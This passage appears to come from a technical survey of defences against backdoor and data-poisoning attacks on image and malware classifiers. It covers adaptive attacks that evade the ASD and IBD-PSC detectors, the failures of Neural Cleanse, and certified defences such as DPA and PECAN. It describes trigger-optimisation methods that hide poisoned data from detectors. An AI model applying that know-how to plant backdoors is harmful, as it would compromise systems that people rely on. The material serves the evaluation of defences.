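The adaptive attack tries to hide poisoned images from ASD by making the error on them fall slowly during training. The attacker knows the dataset and the type of network but doesn't control training. They train their own clean model and look for a faint trigger pattern that gives poisoned images small gradients. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% of the time with ASD. ASD also reduced the success rate of a second attack, which made poisoned images resemble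 the target class in the network's features, from 99.9% to 1.5%.

The first of these attacks was strong enough to defeat other defences. At three of four trigger strengths, it succeeded more than 99% of the time against anti-backdoor learning, an earlier training-time defence, and at the highest strength it also defeated a second defence. ASD kept the attack's success rate below 1.5% at all four strengths.

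Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because a trigger optimised on the attacker's clean model doesn't transfer well to the model the defender trains. That is a limitation of the attack, and an attacker with the same knowledge could run the published defence and optimise the trigger against the models it produces. Their stated objective also includes a term meant to enlarge the gradients of clean images, but as written that term doesn't contain the trigger, so it can't affect the search for one.

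Neither attack targeted the 100 trusted images that ASD starts from. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues poisoned some of those images. The defence held with up to three poisoned images, but with four, a blended attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and a clean-label attack 98.9%. The threat model excludes this case by assuming that the starting images are clean, so the developer's guarantee depends on how well they check those 100 images.

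*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more power. Its detector works on a finished model and uses the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features passing through the network. The defender multiplies their learned settings by 1.5, starting from the last layer and working backwards. The altered model becomes less confident in its original answer on ordinary inputs but stays confident on triggered ones. The defender averages this confidence over five such models and rejects an input if the average is above 0.9. To choose how many layers to alter in the first model, the defender adds layers until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images.

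Their attacker knows all of this and controls training. The attacker minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{amplified}},$$

where the second term is the error of an altered model on clean images. If the altered model still handles clean images well, clean and triggered inputs should look alike to the detector. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC nevertheless stayed between 81.9% and 99.6%, depending on α and the type of trigger. With the BadNets trigger, the attack also reduced clean accuracy to between 77.5% and 89.1%, compared with 94.4% for a model without a backdoor.

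Hou and colleagues explain that the defender's procedure adjusted to the new model by altering 15 layers instead of the usual 10, including layers that the attacker had not prepared. They present this as a strength of the defence, but it also shows that the attacker optimised against one fixed choice of layers. An attacker with complete knowledge could repeat the layer selection during training, or prepare the model for several choices at once.

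In Hou and colleagues' second design, the attacker trains the altered models to be less confident on triggered images. With the BadNets trigger and the lightest setting, the attack succeeded 88.7% of the time and the AUROC fell to 87.7%, but clean accuracy was only 83.2%. At a heavier setting, clean accuracy fell to 10.1%, the level of random guessing. Clean accuracy suffered less with WaNet, an attack that uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. One WaNet setting lowered the AUROC to 88.7% with clean accuracy at 85.2%. A user who expects 94% clean accuracy might notice either attack. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may develop more advanced methods.

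### Failures without an adaptive attacker

A defence can also fail against the attacks it was designed for. Qiu and colleagues re-ran three well-known methods for inspecting finished models, using the original code and small, fixed triggers of the kind they were meant to find. They varied ordinary conditions such as the dataset, network type and defence settings.

Neural Cleanse can't work on a model with only two classes. Suppose the patches it reconstructs have sizes $t_1<t_2$. The median is halfway between them, so each size differs from it by $(t_2-t_1)/2$. With its constant factor included, the outlier index for the smaller patch is

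$$\frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826\times(t_2-t_1)/2}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx 0.67.$$

Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor only when its anomaly index is above 2. For a two-class model, the index has the same value, below 2, for every pair of patches. Neural Cleanse therefore declares every two-class model clean, including any spam filter or medical test with a yes-or-no answer.

Qiu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse on four large networks, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The trigger covered 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in five. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination, so these counts could change with more runs. But the gap between the two models'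 anomaly indices tended to shrink as networks got deeper.

The other two methods did no better. ABS looks for a few units that carry the backdoor, and it missed an attack with an ordinary poisoning rate of 11%. MNTD trains a second model to recognise backdoored models from many examples. Its average scores were good, but it couldn't reliably classify a single model, and a small change to its settings made it fail. Qiu and colleagues considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three.

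Settings matter for repair methods too. Gao and colleagues tried fine-pruning on a BadNets model with eight different shares of the units removed. Removing 80% reduced the attack success rate to 1.8%, but the other seven shares left it at 100%. Their comparison used the best result, which was generous to a competing method. A real defender couldn't choose the setting this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, fine-pruning left the success rate of the same kind of attack at 100%.

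A detector's AUROC on a backdoored model also doesn't show how many legitimate inputs the detector will reject. Huang and colleagues tested two detectors that screen inputs, TeCo and SCALE-UP. On a model with a BadNets backdoor, their AUROCs were 81.1% and 78.8%. On a clean model they were 45.1% and 51.0%, so a user who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor may reject many legitimate inputs. IBD-PSC did better in its designers' tests, wrongly rejecting at most about 3% of inputs on clean CIFAR-10 models. But on a model with the WaNet backdoor, it rejected 69.2% of the clean images in the target class, even though its AUROC was 98.4%.

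Outside evaluators have no stake in a defence passing. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, NIST scored detectors on models that their designers had not seen. This prevents designers from tuning a method to the test, but the hidden models contain a finite set of backdoors, and a good score only shows how well a detector handles that set.

### The case for heuristic defences

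Defenders can fairly object that many published attacks assume too powerful an attacker. The methods of Tan and Shokri and of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require the attacker to control training or the training code. An attacker who can only post poisoned images online controls neither, and a developer who trains their own model can reasonably ignore those attacks.

Someone who poisons data also has to act first. The developer can choose a defence afterwards, perhaps one that didn't exist when the attacker made the poison. This gives the developer an advantage, but the attacker can still change the trigger at test time. The attack on BaDExpert did this, although it required a copy of the model.

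Heuristic defences also make attacks harder. When Xie and colleagues lowered a blended trigger's opacity from 20% to 15% to avoid BaDExpert, the attack success rate fell from 90.6% to 51.6%, but the detector's AUROC only fell from 99.2% to 98.4%. An attacker who needs a large, visible trigger may be unable to use it in front of a security camera, and a backdoored model that loses ten points of clean accuracy may never be adopted.

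Both defences have little effect on clean accuracy. BaDExpert reduced it by 0.9 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10 and by about 0.1 points on ImageNet. ASD also reduced it by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, but on a subset of ImageNet it raised accuracy on average. For a developer worried about careless attackers who reuse published methods, a defence that stops most of them with so little loss of accuracy is worth having. But it is a poor basis for a safety claim about a system that a capable attacker has reason to target, because that attacker will look for cases the tests left out.

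### Questions to ask about a defence

- What can the attacker change under the stated threat model, and did the test attack make use of all of it?
- Who designed the adaptive attack, and has anyone else tried to break the defence?
- Did the attacker optimise against the whole defence, including any step that chooses settings automatically?
- Is the published figure the attacker's best result or an average over several attempts?
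- Does the same attack defeat similar defences? If it defeats none of them, it may simply be weak.
- Could a defender who has never seen the trigger have chosen the same settings?
- How often does the defence raise a false alarm on a clean model, and on clean inputs from the target class?
- Does the defence still work with two classes, a deeper network or a different dataset?

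## What a certificate must state

A certificate's usefulness depends on how it defines the attacks it covers. For backdoor attacks, that definition has to include changes to both the training data and the test input.

### Training and prediction as one function

Let *A* be a training algorithm, *D* a dataset and *x* an input. Training produces the model *A*(*D*), which then assigns *x* a label. Rose and Oprea treat the two steps as a single function,

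$$F(D,x)=A(D)(x),$$

which takes a whole dataset and one input and returns one label.

The same dataset and input must always give the same label, or it would make no sense to ask whether an attack changed the prediction. Training a neural network usually involves randomness, for instance in the starting weights. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), a certified defence that combines the votes of many models, removes this randomness by fixing the random seeds. Rose and Oprea instead average the predictions over the randomness and fix a rule for ties.

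Now let $\mathcal{S}(D)$ be the set of datasets that the attacker could turn *D* into, and $\mathcal{T}(x)$ the set of inputs that the attacker could turn *x* into. Each set includes the original, since the attacker may choose to change nothing. A joint certificate for *D* and *x* is a proof that

$$F(D',x')=F(D,x)\quad\text{for every } D'\in\mathcal{S}(D)\text{ and every } x'\in\mathcal{T}(x).$$

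The left side is the poisoned model's prediction on the triggered input, and the right side is the clean model's prediction on the clean input. "Every" includes triggers that match the poison, triggers that differ from image to image, and attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The definition doesn't require $F(D,x)$ to be correct. If the clean model misclassifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a certificate for that prediction guarantees only that the mistake will persist.

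### Four limits on the attacker

Rose and Oprea's four limits define both sets:

- *m* is the number of training examples the attacker may alter.
- $\varepsilon_f$ is the largest change to the features of each altered example, such as the pixel values of an image.
- $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest change to the label of each altered example.
- $\varepsilon_{te}$ is the largest change to the test input.

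The certificate must also state how it measures distance, because these limits mean little otherwise. The ℓ<sub>0</sub> distance counts the altered pixels, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> distance is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker turns nine black pixels white, the ℓ<sub>0</sub> distance is 9, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance is 3 and the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> distance is 1. For labels, the distance is usually 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes, so $\varepsilon_l=0$ rules out false labels and $\varepsilon_l=1$ allows any label.

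A certificate must state separate limits for training and test inputs because an attacker can use a trigger at one strength in training and another at test time, as Chen and colleagues did with a sunglasses trigger.

Familiar kinds of attack correspond to particular choices of the four limits:

| $(m,\ \varepsilon_f,\ \varepsilon_l,\ \varepsilon_{te})$ | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| $(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ \varepsilon)$ | Change only the test input, as in an evasion attack |
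| $(m,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0)$ | Give *m* training examples false labels |
| $(m,\ \infty,\ 1,\ 0)$ | Replace *m* training examples with anything at all |
| $(m,\ \varepsilon,\ 0,\ \varepsilon)$ | Alter *m* examples slightly, keep their labels and add a small trigger at test time |
| $(m,\ \infty,\ 1,\ \varepsilon)$ | Replace *m* examples with anything at all and add a small trigger at test time |

Rose and Oprea let the attacker replace training examples but not add or remove any. BadNets added poisoned copies to the training set, so a certificate against replacements doesn't strictly cover it. Zhang and colleagues instead cover every dataset that the attacker can reach from *D* by adding or deleting up to *r* examples. Replacing an example takes one deletion and one addition, so replacing ten examples counts as 20 changes toward *r*.

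A tighter limit on one part of an attack can allow a looser limit on another, so Rose and Oprea describe all the combinations of limits under which a prediction is safe. In their MNIST tests without a trigger, they could certify against many more altered examples when each could change by at most 1 in ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance than when the changes had no size limit. Raising the limit to 2 removed most of that advantage.

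### Why two separate proofs are not enough

A joint certificate includes an evasion certificate for the clean model, because the attacker may leave the training data alone. It also includes a training-only certificate for the clean input, because the attacker may leave out the trigger. But those two certificates together don't amount to a joint one. The table shows a successful backdoor attack on a stop sign.

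| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | stop | stop |
| Poisoned training data | stop | speed limit |

The evasion certificate guarantees that predictions agree across the top row, and the training-only certificate guarantees that they agree down the left column. Both guarantees hold here, but the attack still succeeds because neither covers the bottom right cell.

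Two separate proofs can reach that cell if the training-only certificate applies to the triggered input *x′*. Then

$$F(D',x')=F(D,x')=F(D,x),$$

where the training-only certificate gives the first equality and the evasion certificate gives the second. But the attacker chooses the trigger, so the defender would need a training-only certificate for every *x′* in $\mathcal{T}(x)$. A trigger of nine grey pixels in a known position, each with 256 possible values, already allows about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> patterns, far too many to certify one by one.

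Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of certificate on EMBER, a malware detection dataset with 600,000 training examples. The attacker altered 0.1% of the training examples and then changed up to three of the 2,351 features of each malware file, so that the model would label it harmless. DPA (Deep Partition Aggregation) certifies against changes to the training data, CROWN-IBP against changes to the test input, and PECAN against both together. Each defence gave no answer when it couldn't certify a label.

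| Defence | Wrong answers, triggered malware | No answer, triggered malware | Wrong answers, clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – | 1.6% |
| DPA | 33.9% | 24.2% | 15.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 6.6% | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 68.4% | 1.1% |

PECAN's 2.2% is consistent with its proof. If the attack stayed within the proof's limits, PECAN would have made the same mistakes on the same files with clean training data and no trigger.

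CROWN-IBP did almost as well, and it answered correctly 28.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for PECAN. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the poisoned model itself, so its certificates cover the bottom row of the stop sign table. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise point out that a model certifiably robust to small changes in its input is also robust to equally small triggers. But such a certificate can't rule out that the poison changed the model's answer on the clean file. That limitation seems to have mattered little in this attack, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a joint certificate is worth the trouble. The stop sign example is the better argument, because it shows that the attack can succeed even when both separate guarantees hold.

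### What "arbitrary triggers" can mean

The claim that a defence stops arbitrary triggers may mean that it stops any trigger up to a certain size. A joint certificate can guarantee this. If the limit is nine pixels, the certificate covers every pattern of up to nine pixels in every position, including patterns that differ from image to image.

If the claim means triggers of any size, no useful classifier can have a joint certificate. Suppose $\mathcal{T}(x)$ contains every possible input and the certificate holds for a single *D* and *x*. The attacker may leave the data alone, so we can set $D'=D$. The definition then gives

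$$F(D,x')=F(D,x)\quad\text{for every possible input } x'.$$

The clean model therefore gives every input the same label. With ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on how much the attacker can poison. It works because an unlimited trigger could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, which would also change the correct answer.

Even a small limit can be too large for some inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a handwritten 1 with a horizontal line added at the top, which should change the model's answer. Suppose the line takes up six pixels and turns the 1 into a 7. An image with half the line is three pixels away from each digit. If the trigger limit is three pixels, a certificate for the 1 requires the model to label this halfway image "1", while a certificate for the 7 requires the label "7". The model can't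 have correct, certified predictions for both digits unless the limit is two pixels or fewer. In general, a model can be certifiably right about two images with different labels only if the limit is less than half the distance between them.

A certificate must also state a limit on how much the attacker can change the training data. Suppose the attacker may alter any number of training examples by any amount, so that $\mathcal{S}(D)$ contains every dataset of the same size. If the algorithm would label *x* "cat" after training on one of these datasets and "dog" after training on another, then $F(D,x)$ would have to equal both. A certificate is therefore possible only if the algorithm gives *x* the same label whatever the training data, which means it has learned nothing about *x*.

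Defences avoid this by limiting either the number of changes or their size. DPA limits how many examples the attacker can replace, but not what replaces them. RAB, which adds noise to the training data, limits the combined size of the changes but lets the attacker spread them over the whole dataset.

If an attacker can change labels as well as images, a certificate must limit both. Suppose a two-class learning algorithm treats the classes alike, so that swapping every training label swaps its predictions. An attacker who can flip half the labels could flip either the first half of the dataset or the second half. The two resulting datasets have opposite labels on every example, so the algorithm makes opposite predictions for *x* when trained on them, and one of those predictions must differ from $F(D,x)$. No certificate for such an algorithm can therefore cover false labels on half the data.

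A training-only certificate can leave the trigger unlimited. It concerns one fixed input *z*, which may already contain a trigger of any size, and proves that

$$F(D',z)=F(D,z)\quad\text{for every } D'\in\mathcal{S}(D).$$

The certificate compares two models on the same input, one trained with the poison and one without it, so it never requires a cat and a dog to have the same label. If the certificate holds, planting the backdoor did not change the prediction on that input.

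But the trigger may also fool a clean model. DPA's wrong answers in the malware test are an example. Its certificates covered the 600 altered training examples, so if the attack stayed within that limit, DPA would have given the same wrong answers on those triggered files after training on clean data. The attacker had picked features that strongly influence whether the model classifies a file as harmless, so changing them unsurprisingly worked without poisoned training data. DPA may also have misclassified some of these files without the trigger, since it often made mistakes on the clean test set.

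How much this matters depends on the trigger. For a trigger that hardly affects a clean model, such as the one in Gu and colleagues' retraining experiment, a training-only certificate provides most of what a user wants. It provides much less if the attacker designs the trigger to also work as an evasion attack. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that some published work on backdoor certificates uses definitions that don't cover joint changes, so a user should check what "certified" means.

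### Radius, accuracy and abstention

A prediction's certified radius is the largest attack against which the defender can prove that the prediction won't change. Researchers usually fix the other limits on the attack and give the radius as a number of poisoned training examples. The prediction may also withstand larger attacks, because a method can fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe.

Certified accuracy at attack size *m* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *m*. For *N* test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$ and certified radii $r_i$, it is

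$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : F(D,x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ r_i\geq m\,\}.$$

Suppose a joint method gives these results on five test inputs:

| Input | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 12 |
| 2 | correct | 6 |
| 3 | correct | 0 |
| 4 | correct | none |
| 5 | wrong | 9 |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 60% at a radius of zero altered training examples, 40% at five and 20% at ten. No attack that alters five training examples and stays within the other limits can therefore push accuracy on these inputs below 40%. A radius of zero still means that no trigger within the limit can change the prediction if the training data is clean. The method can't prove even that for input 4. Input 5 never counts toward certified accuracy because its certified prediction is wrong.

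Published radii aren't always comparable, because papers count changes differently. The attack on EMBER altered 600 examples, which Rose and Oprea would count as 600 changes and Zhang and colleagues would count as 1,200.

A defence can abstain, giving no answer, when the certified radius is too small. On EMBER, PECAN abstained on 68.4% of the triggered malware and 56.4% of the clean test set. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer every time, its wrong answers on triggered malware rose from 2.2% to 25.5%. They warn that an attacker might try to make a system abstain so often that it becomes useless, and suggest passing the inputs it abstains on to a person.

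Certificates can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate, such as PECAN's, is certain as long as its assumptions hold. A probabilistic certificate relies on an average over random versions of the data. The defender can only estimate this average by training a sample of models, so the certificate has a small chance of being invalid. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and set the permitted chance of error at 0.001. The error comes from the defender's random sampling, so an attacker who can't predict the sample can't make an error more likely by designing a better attack.

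Errors can add up across predictions. If a defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error for each of 10,000 predictions, up to ten certificates may be invalid on average. To limit the chance of any error to 0.1%, the defender can divide that 0.1% equally among the predictions, allowing each a one-in-ten-million chance. Zhang and colleagues note that this lets a defender reuse the same models for a fixed number of predictions before training new ones. With a deterministic method, the defender can reuse them indefinitely.

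### Certificates computed on poisoned data

The definition starts from clean data, but a developer may have only a poisoned dataset $\tilde{D}$ and a triggered input $\tilde{x}$. Zhang and colleagues prove that PECAN's certificate is still valid in this case. The argument rests on symmetry:

1. The developer computes a certificate for $\tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{x}$. It guarantees the same prediction for every dataset and input within the limits of that pair.
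2. If the attacker turned *D* into $\tilde{D}$ with *r* additions and deletions, then reversing them turns $\tilde{D}$ back into *D*, also in *r* steps. Similarly, *x* is as far from $\tilde{x}$ as $\tilde{x}$ is from *x*.
3. The clean pair is therefore among those that the certificate covers, so $F(\tilde{D},\tilde{x})=F(D,x)$.

A certificate holds only if the attack stayed within the stated limits. The calculation can't confirm this, so the developer has to justify the limits in some other way, for instance by knowing how many examples each contributor could have supplied. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are.

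The argument also fails if the limits cover changes in only one direction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats additions and deletions separately because this can give stronger guarantees. If an attacker added ten examples, the developer would have to delete ten to recover the clean data, so a certificate computed on the poisoned data must cover ten deletions.

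Poison can also shrink the radius that the developer finds. If we ignore the trigger, a prediction might stay the same for every dataset within 20 alterations of the clean one. An attacker who alters 15 examples then can't change the prediction. But only datasets within five alterations of the poisoned one are sure to lie within 20 of the clean one, so the developer may be able to certify a radius of only five. The clean data is 15 alterations away, outside that radius, so a cautious system would abstain. An original radius of 30 would have left 15, just enough to reach the clean data. Certified accuracy measured on clean data can therefore overstate how often a system under attack will give a certified answer.

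### A patch, a natural feature and a false label

Suppose an attacker puts a white 3 × 3 patch on the black background of 100 MNIST training images, gives them false labels and uses the same patch at test time. With ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance and pixel values from 0 to 1, a joint certificate must allow for at least $(100,\ 3,\ 1,\ 3)$. In their backdoor tests on MNIST, Rose and Oprea limited the feature changes in training and at test time to 1 each and did not allow false labels. On the same scale, a limit of 1 lets the attacker turn one black pixel white, or brighten each of nine pixels by a third. Those certificates would cover a single-pixel trigger like the one in BadNets, but not the false labels used with it or the full-strength 3 × 3 patch.

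A semantic trigger, such as a green car, needs no change to the photograph at test time, so $\varepsilon_{te}$ can be zero. If the attacker planted the trigger by poisoning the data, a training-only certificate for the photograph covers it, however much of the picture the car fills. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that certification is not effective against semantic backdoors, which is true of evasion certificates, since these compare a photograph with slightly altered versions of itself. A training-only certificate doesn't cover Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attack, which replaces the algorithm *A* by changing the training code, because all the definitions above assume that *A* stays fixed.

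False labels alone can plant a semantic backdoor. For example, an attacker could relabel all 30 images of green cars in CIFAR as birds. The limits for this attack are $(30,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0)$, which Zhang and colleagues would count as 60 additions and deletions. A certificate that assumes correct labels would not cover this attack, even if it allowed thousands of altered images and a large trigger.

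## Splitting the training data and taking a vote

When a developer trains one network on all the data, a single poisoned example can in principle influence every prediction. If the developer instead trains many small models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote among them, one added example can affect only one vote. The winning margin then shows how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to change the result. Rose and Oprea call voting the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning.

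### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard version, known as DPA. It has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a whole number. The developer divides this number by *k*, and the remainder decides which of *k* parts the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. The developer trains one base model on each part.
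3. Each base model votes for a label on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one example at the top would move every later example into the next part, and all the base models would change. With the hash, every other example stays in the same part.

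To make training repeatable, Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and give each part its own fixed random seed. Using different seeds makes the base models' mistakes less alike.

### From the margin to a radius

Let $V_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label *c* on input *x*, and let $V_{c'}$ be the number for another label *c′*. The certified radius is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{V_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(V_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

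where the half brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if *c′* would win a tie against *c* and 0 otherwise.

The proof is short:

1. Adding or deleting one training example changes one part, so *r* additions and deletions change at most *r* parts.
2. All the other base models have the same training data and the same seed as before, so they vote the same way.
3. The winning label loses at most *r* votes and any other label gains at most *r*. The margin between them shrinks by at most 2*r*, which isn't enough to change the winner.

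For example, suppose 50 base models classify a traffic sign, and 38 vote "stop", 8 vote "speed limit" and 4 vote for other labels. "Stop" leads "speed limit" by 30 votes, so the radius is half of that, or 15. If an attacker turns 15 votes for "stop" into votes for "speed limit", the two labels tie at 23, and "stop" still wins if it comes before "speed limit" in the list of labels. If it comes after, the radius is 14.

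An altered example counts as two changes here too, because the new version can hash to a different part, so two base models may change their votes. A radius of 15 therefore covers 15 added examples but only seven altered ones. A false label counts as only one change if the hash ignores labels, as Levine and Feizi's does, because the relabelled image stays in the same part and can affect only one vote.

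The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, whether that is false labels, visible patches, random noise or the output of an optimisation method that nobody has thought of yet. One added example can at worst give the attacker complete control of one base model, and the formula is based on that worst case.

### How much accuracy the vote costs

With *k* base models, the margin can't exceed *k*, so the radius can't exceed *k*/2. A larger radius requires more parts, but each part then has fewer examples, which makes the base models worse. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In the table, the median radius is the largest number of additions and deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

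| Dataset | Parts | Average examples per part | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
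| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that a base model can learn something useful from 20 examples, and the vote corrects most of its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the median radius falls when the developer uses more parts, because the base models become too inaccurate to agree. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack.

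Levine and Feizi got much better results by assuming that the attacker changes only labels. The developer can then trust the images, so every base model can use features learned from all the training images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this method classified 89.0% of the test images correctly, and the median radius was 392 false labels. The certificate covers the attack that relabels 30 green cars as birds for any photograph with a radius of at least 30. But it fails if the attacker also edits even one image, because every base model uses all the images.

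### What the vote guarantees on a triggered input

The proof works for any fixed input, including one that already carries a trigger of any size, so DPA gives a training-only certificate on triggered inputs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this protection assumes adding the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data.

### PECAN adds a check for triggers

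PECAN, the joint method of Zhang and colleagues, starts with the same partition and vote. It then runs an evasion certificate on each base model to check whether any trigger within a stated limit could change that model's vote. In most of their experiments the check is CROWN-IBP, which bounds the network's output over all the allowed inputs at once. If no allowed trigger can change the label under these bounds, PECAN certifies the vote. Otherwise the base model abstains. Its vote may still be safe, because the calculated bounds are wider than the true ones.

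Let $N_1$ be the number of certified votes for the winning label, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. An abstaining model still helps to choose the winner, but the proof assumes that the attacker controls its vote. After *r* additions and deletions and any allowed trigger,

- the winning label keeps at least $N_1-r$ votes, because at most *r* of its certified models have changed training data;
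- the runner-up has at most $N_2+N_3+r$ votes, which it reaches if the attacker wins every abstaining model and every poisoned one.

The winner is safe as long as the first number is at least as large as the second, with one extra vote if the runner-up would win a tie. Solving for *r* gives

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If the number being halved is negative, PECAN can't certify the prediction at all.

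Suppose there are 1,000 base models, of which 800 are certified for the winning label, 50 are certified for the runner-up and 150 abstain. If the winning label also wins ties, the radius is (800 − 50 − 150)/2 = 300, which covers 300 added examples or 150 altered ones. In the worst case, the winning label falls to 500 votes and the runner-up rises to 50 + 150 + 300 = 500, so the winning label still wins on the tie. If all 150 abstaining models had been certified for the winning label, the radius would have been 450, so each abstention lowers it by one.

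Two separate proofs usually don't combine into a joint certificate, but these do because PECAN applies the evasion certificate to individual base models. A base model whose part of the training data contains no poison is the same model that clean data would have produced, so its evasion certificate holds whatever the attacker does to the other parts. The developer only needs to know that at most *r* base models have changed, not which ones.

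The formula needs a small correction when there are more than two labels. Zhang and colleagues choose the runner-up by counting all votes, certified or not. Suppose 120 of 200 base models are certified for label A, 42 vote for B without being certified, and 38 are certified for C. B is the runner-up with no certified votes, so the published formula gives a radius of (120 − 0 − 42)/2 = 39. But C could get its own 38 votes, the 42 uncertified ones and any that the attacker takes from A, so the proof only supports a radius of (120 − 38 − 42)/2 = 20. To be safe, $N_2$ should be the largest number of certified votes for any label other than the winner.

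### How much PECAN can certify

In their main measurements of certified accuracy, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change one feature of the test input, such as one pixel. They compared PECAN with BagFlip, a probabilistic certificate that combines voting with random noise. On MNIST with 600 parts, PECAN had the higher certified accuracy against attacks that altered up to 0.23% of the training images, or 138 of them. With 1,200 parts, it led against attacks that altered up to 0.42%, and with 3,000 parts it led at every attack size. It also led on CIFAR-10 and the malware dataset EMBER.

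Both methods used simple, fully connected networks in that comparison. When Zhang and colleagues ran BagFlip on MNIST with the convolutional networks its designers had used, PECAN with 3,000 parts did better only when the attacker altered no more than 0.63% of the images. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some predictions and PECAN certified none. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because PECAN covers added and deleted examples, whereas BagFlip covers only altered ones.

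The *k*/2 limit explains why these percentages are so small. Since each altered example counts twice, PECAN can cover at most *k*/4 of them. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, this limit is 750 images, or 1.25% of the data. The CIFAR-10 measurements used up to 100 parts, which allows at most 25 altered images, or 0.05%. The EMBER measurements used up to 400, which allows at most 100 altered files out of 600,000, or less than 0.02%. These limits apply even if every base model is certified for the same label.

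PECAN is reasonably fast on small datasets. Training 3,000 base models for MNIST took 10.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the radius takes almost no time to calculate once the evasion checks are done. BagFlip needed eight hours just to prepare the table it uses to look up radii. But PECAN's evasion checks can be slow on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues report that a stronger evasion certificate took 42 minutes to check a single small photograph on a hundred networks of a common modern type.

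### Tests against real attacks

Zhang and colleagues also ran backdoor attacks against PECAN with triggers larger than one feature. Their attack success rate counts every wrong answer on triggered inputs, including mistakes the model would have made without the trigger. On two image datasets poisoned with BadNets patches, PECAN reduced the average rate from 90.24% to 0.67%. On malware, they report a fall from 66.37% to 2.19% in their summary, but list 67.16% for the undefended model in their detailed results.

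The image average combines two very different results. One dataset consisted of two classes from CIFAR-10, with 0.2% of the training images poisoned and an 8 × 8 patch as the trigger. The undefended model gave wrong answers on 95.5% of triggered images, compared with 6.2% for DPA and 0.9% for PECAN. On MNIST, with 4 × 4 patches in several positions, DPA and PECAN both gave wrong answers on 0.5%, because the setting that Zhang and colleagues chose for PECAN's trigger check made the two methods identical. The MNIST result is therefore evidence for partition voting but not for the added check.

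The PECAN paper chose the setting on each image dataset that gave the largest gap between accuracy and attack success rate, which a developer who has never seen the trigger couldn't measure. On triggered CIFAR-10 images, PECAN gave a correct answer only 22.9% of the time and abstained 77.3% of the time. Friendly Noise, a recent heuristic defence, was right 83.3% of the time and wrong 16.7%, with no abstentions. Which result is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

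The malware tests show most clearly why partition voting alone can fail. Zhang and colleagues tried triggers of one and two features as well as the three-feature trigger, again altering 600 of EMBER's training examples.

| Features in the trigger | Wrong answers, no defence | Wrong answers, DPA | Wrong answers, PECAN | PECAN gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 25.2% | 3.8% | 46.7% |
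| 2 | 44.3% | 33.9% | 3.4% | 61.3% |
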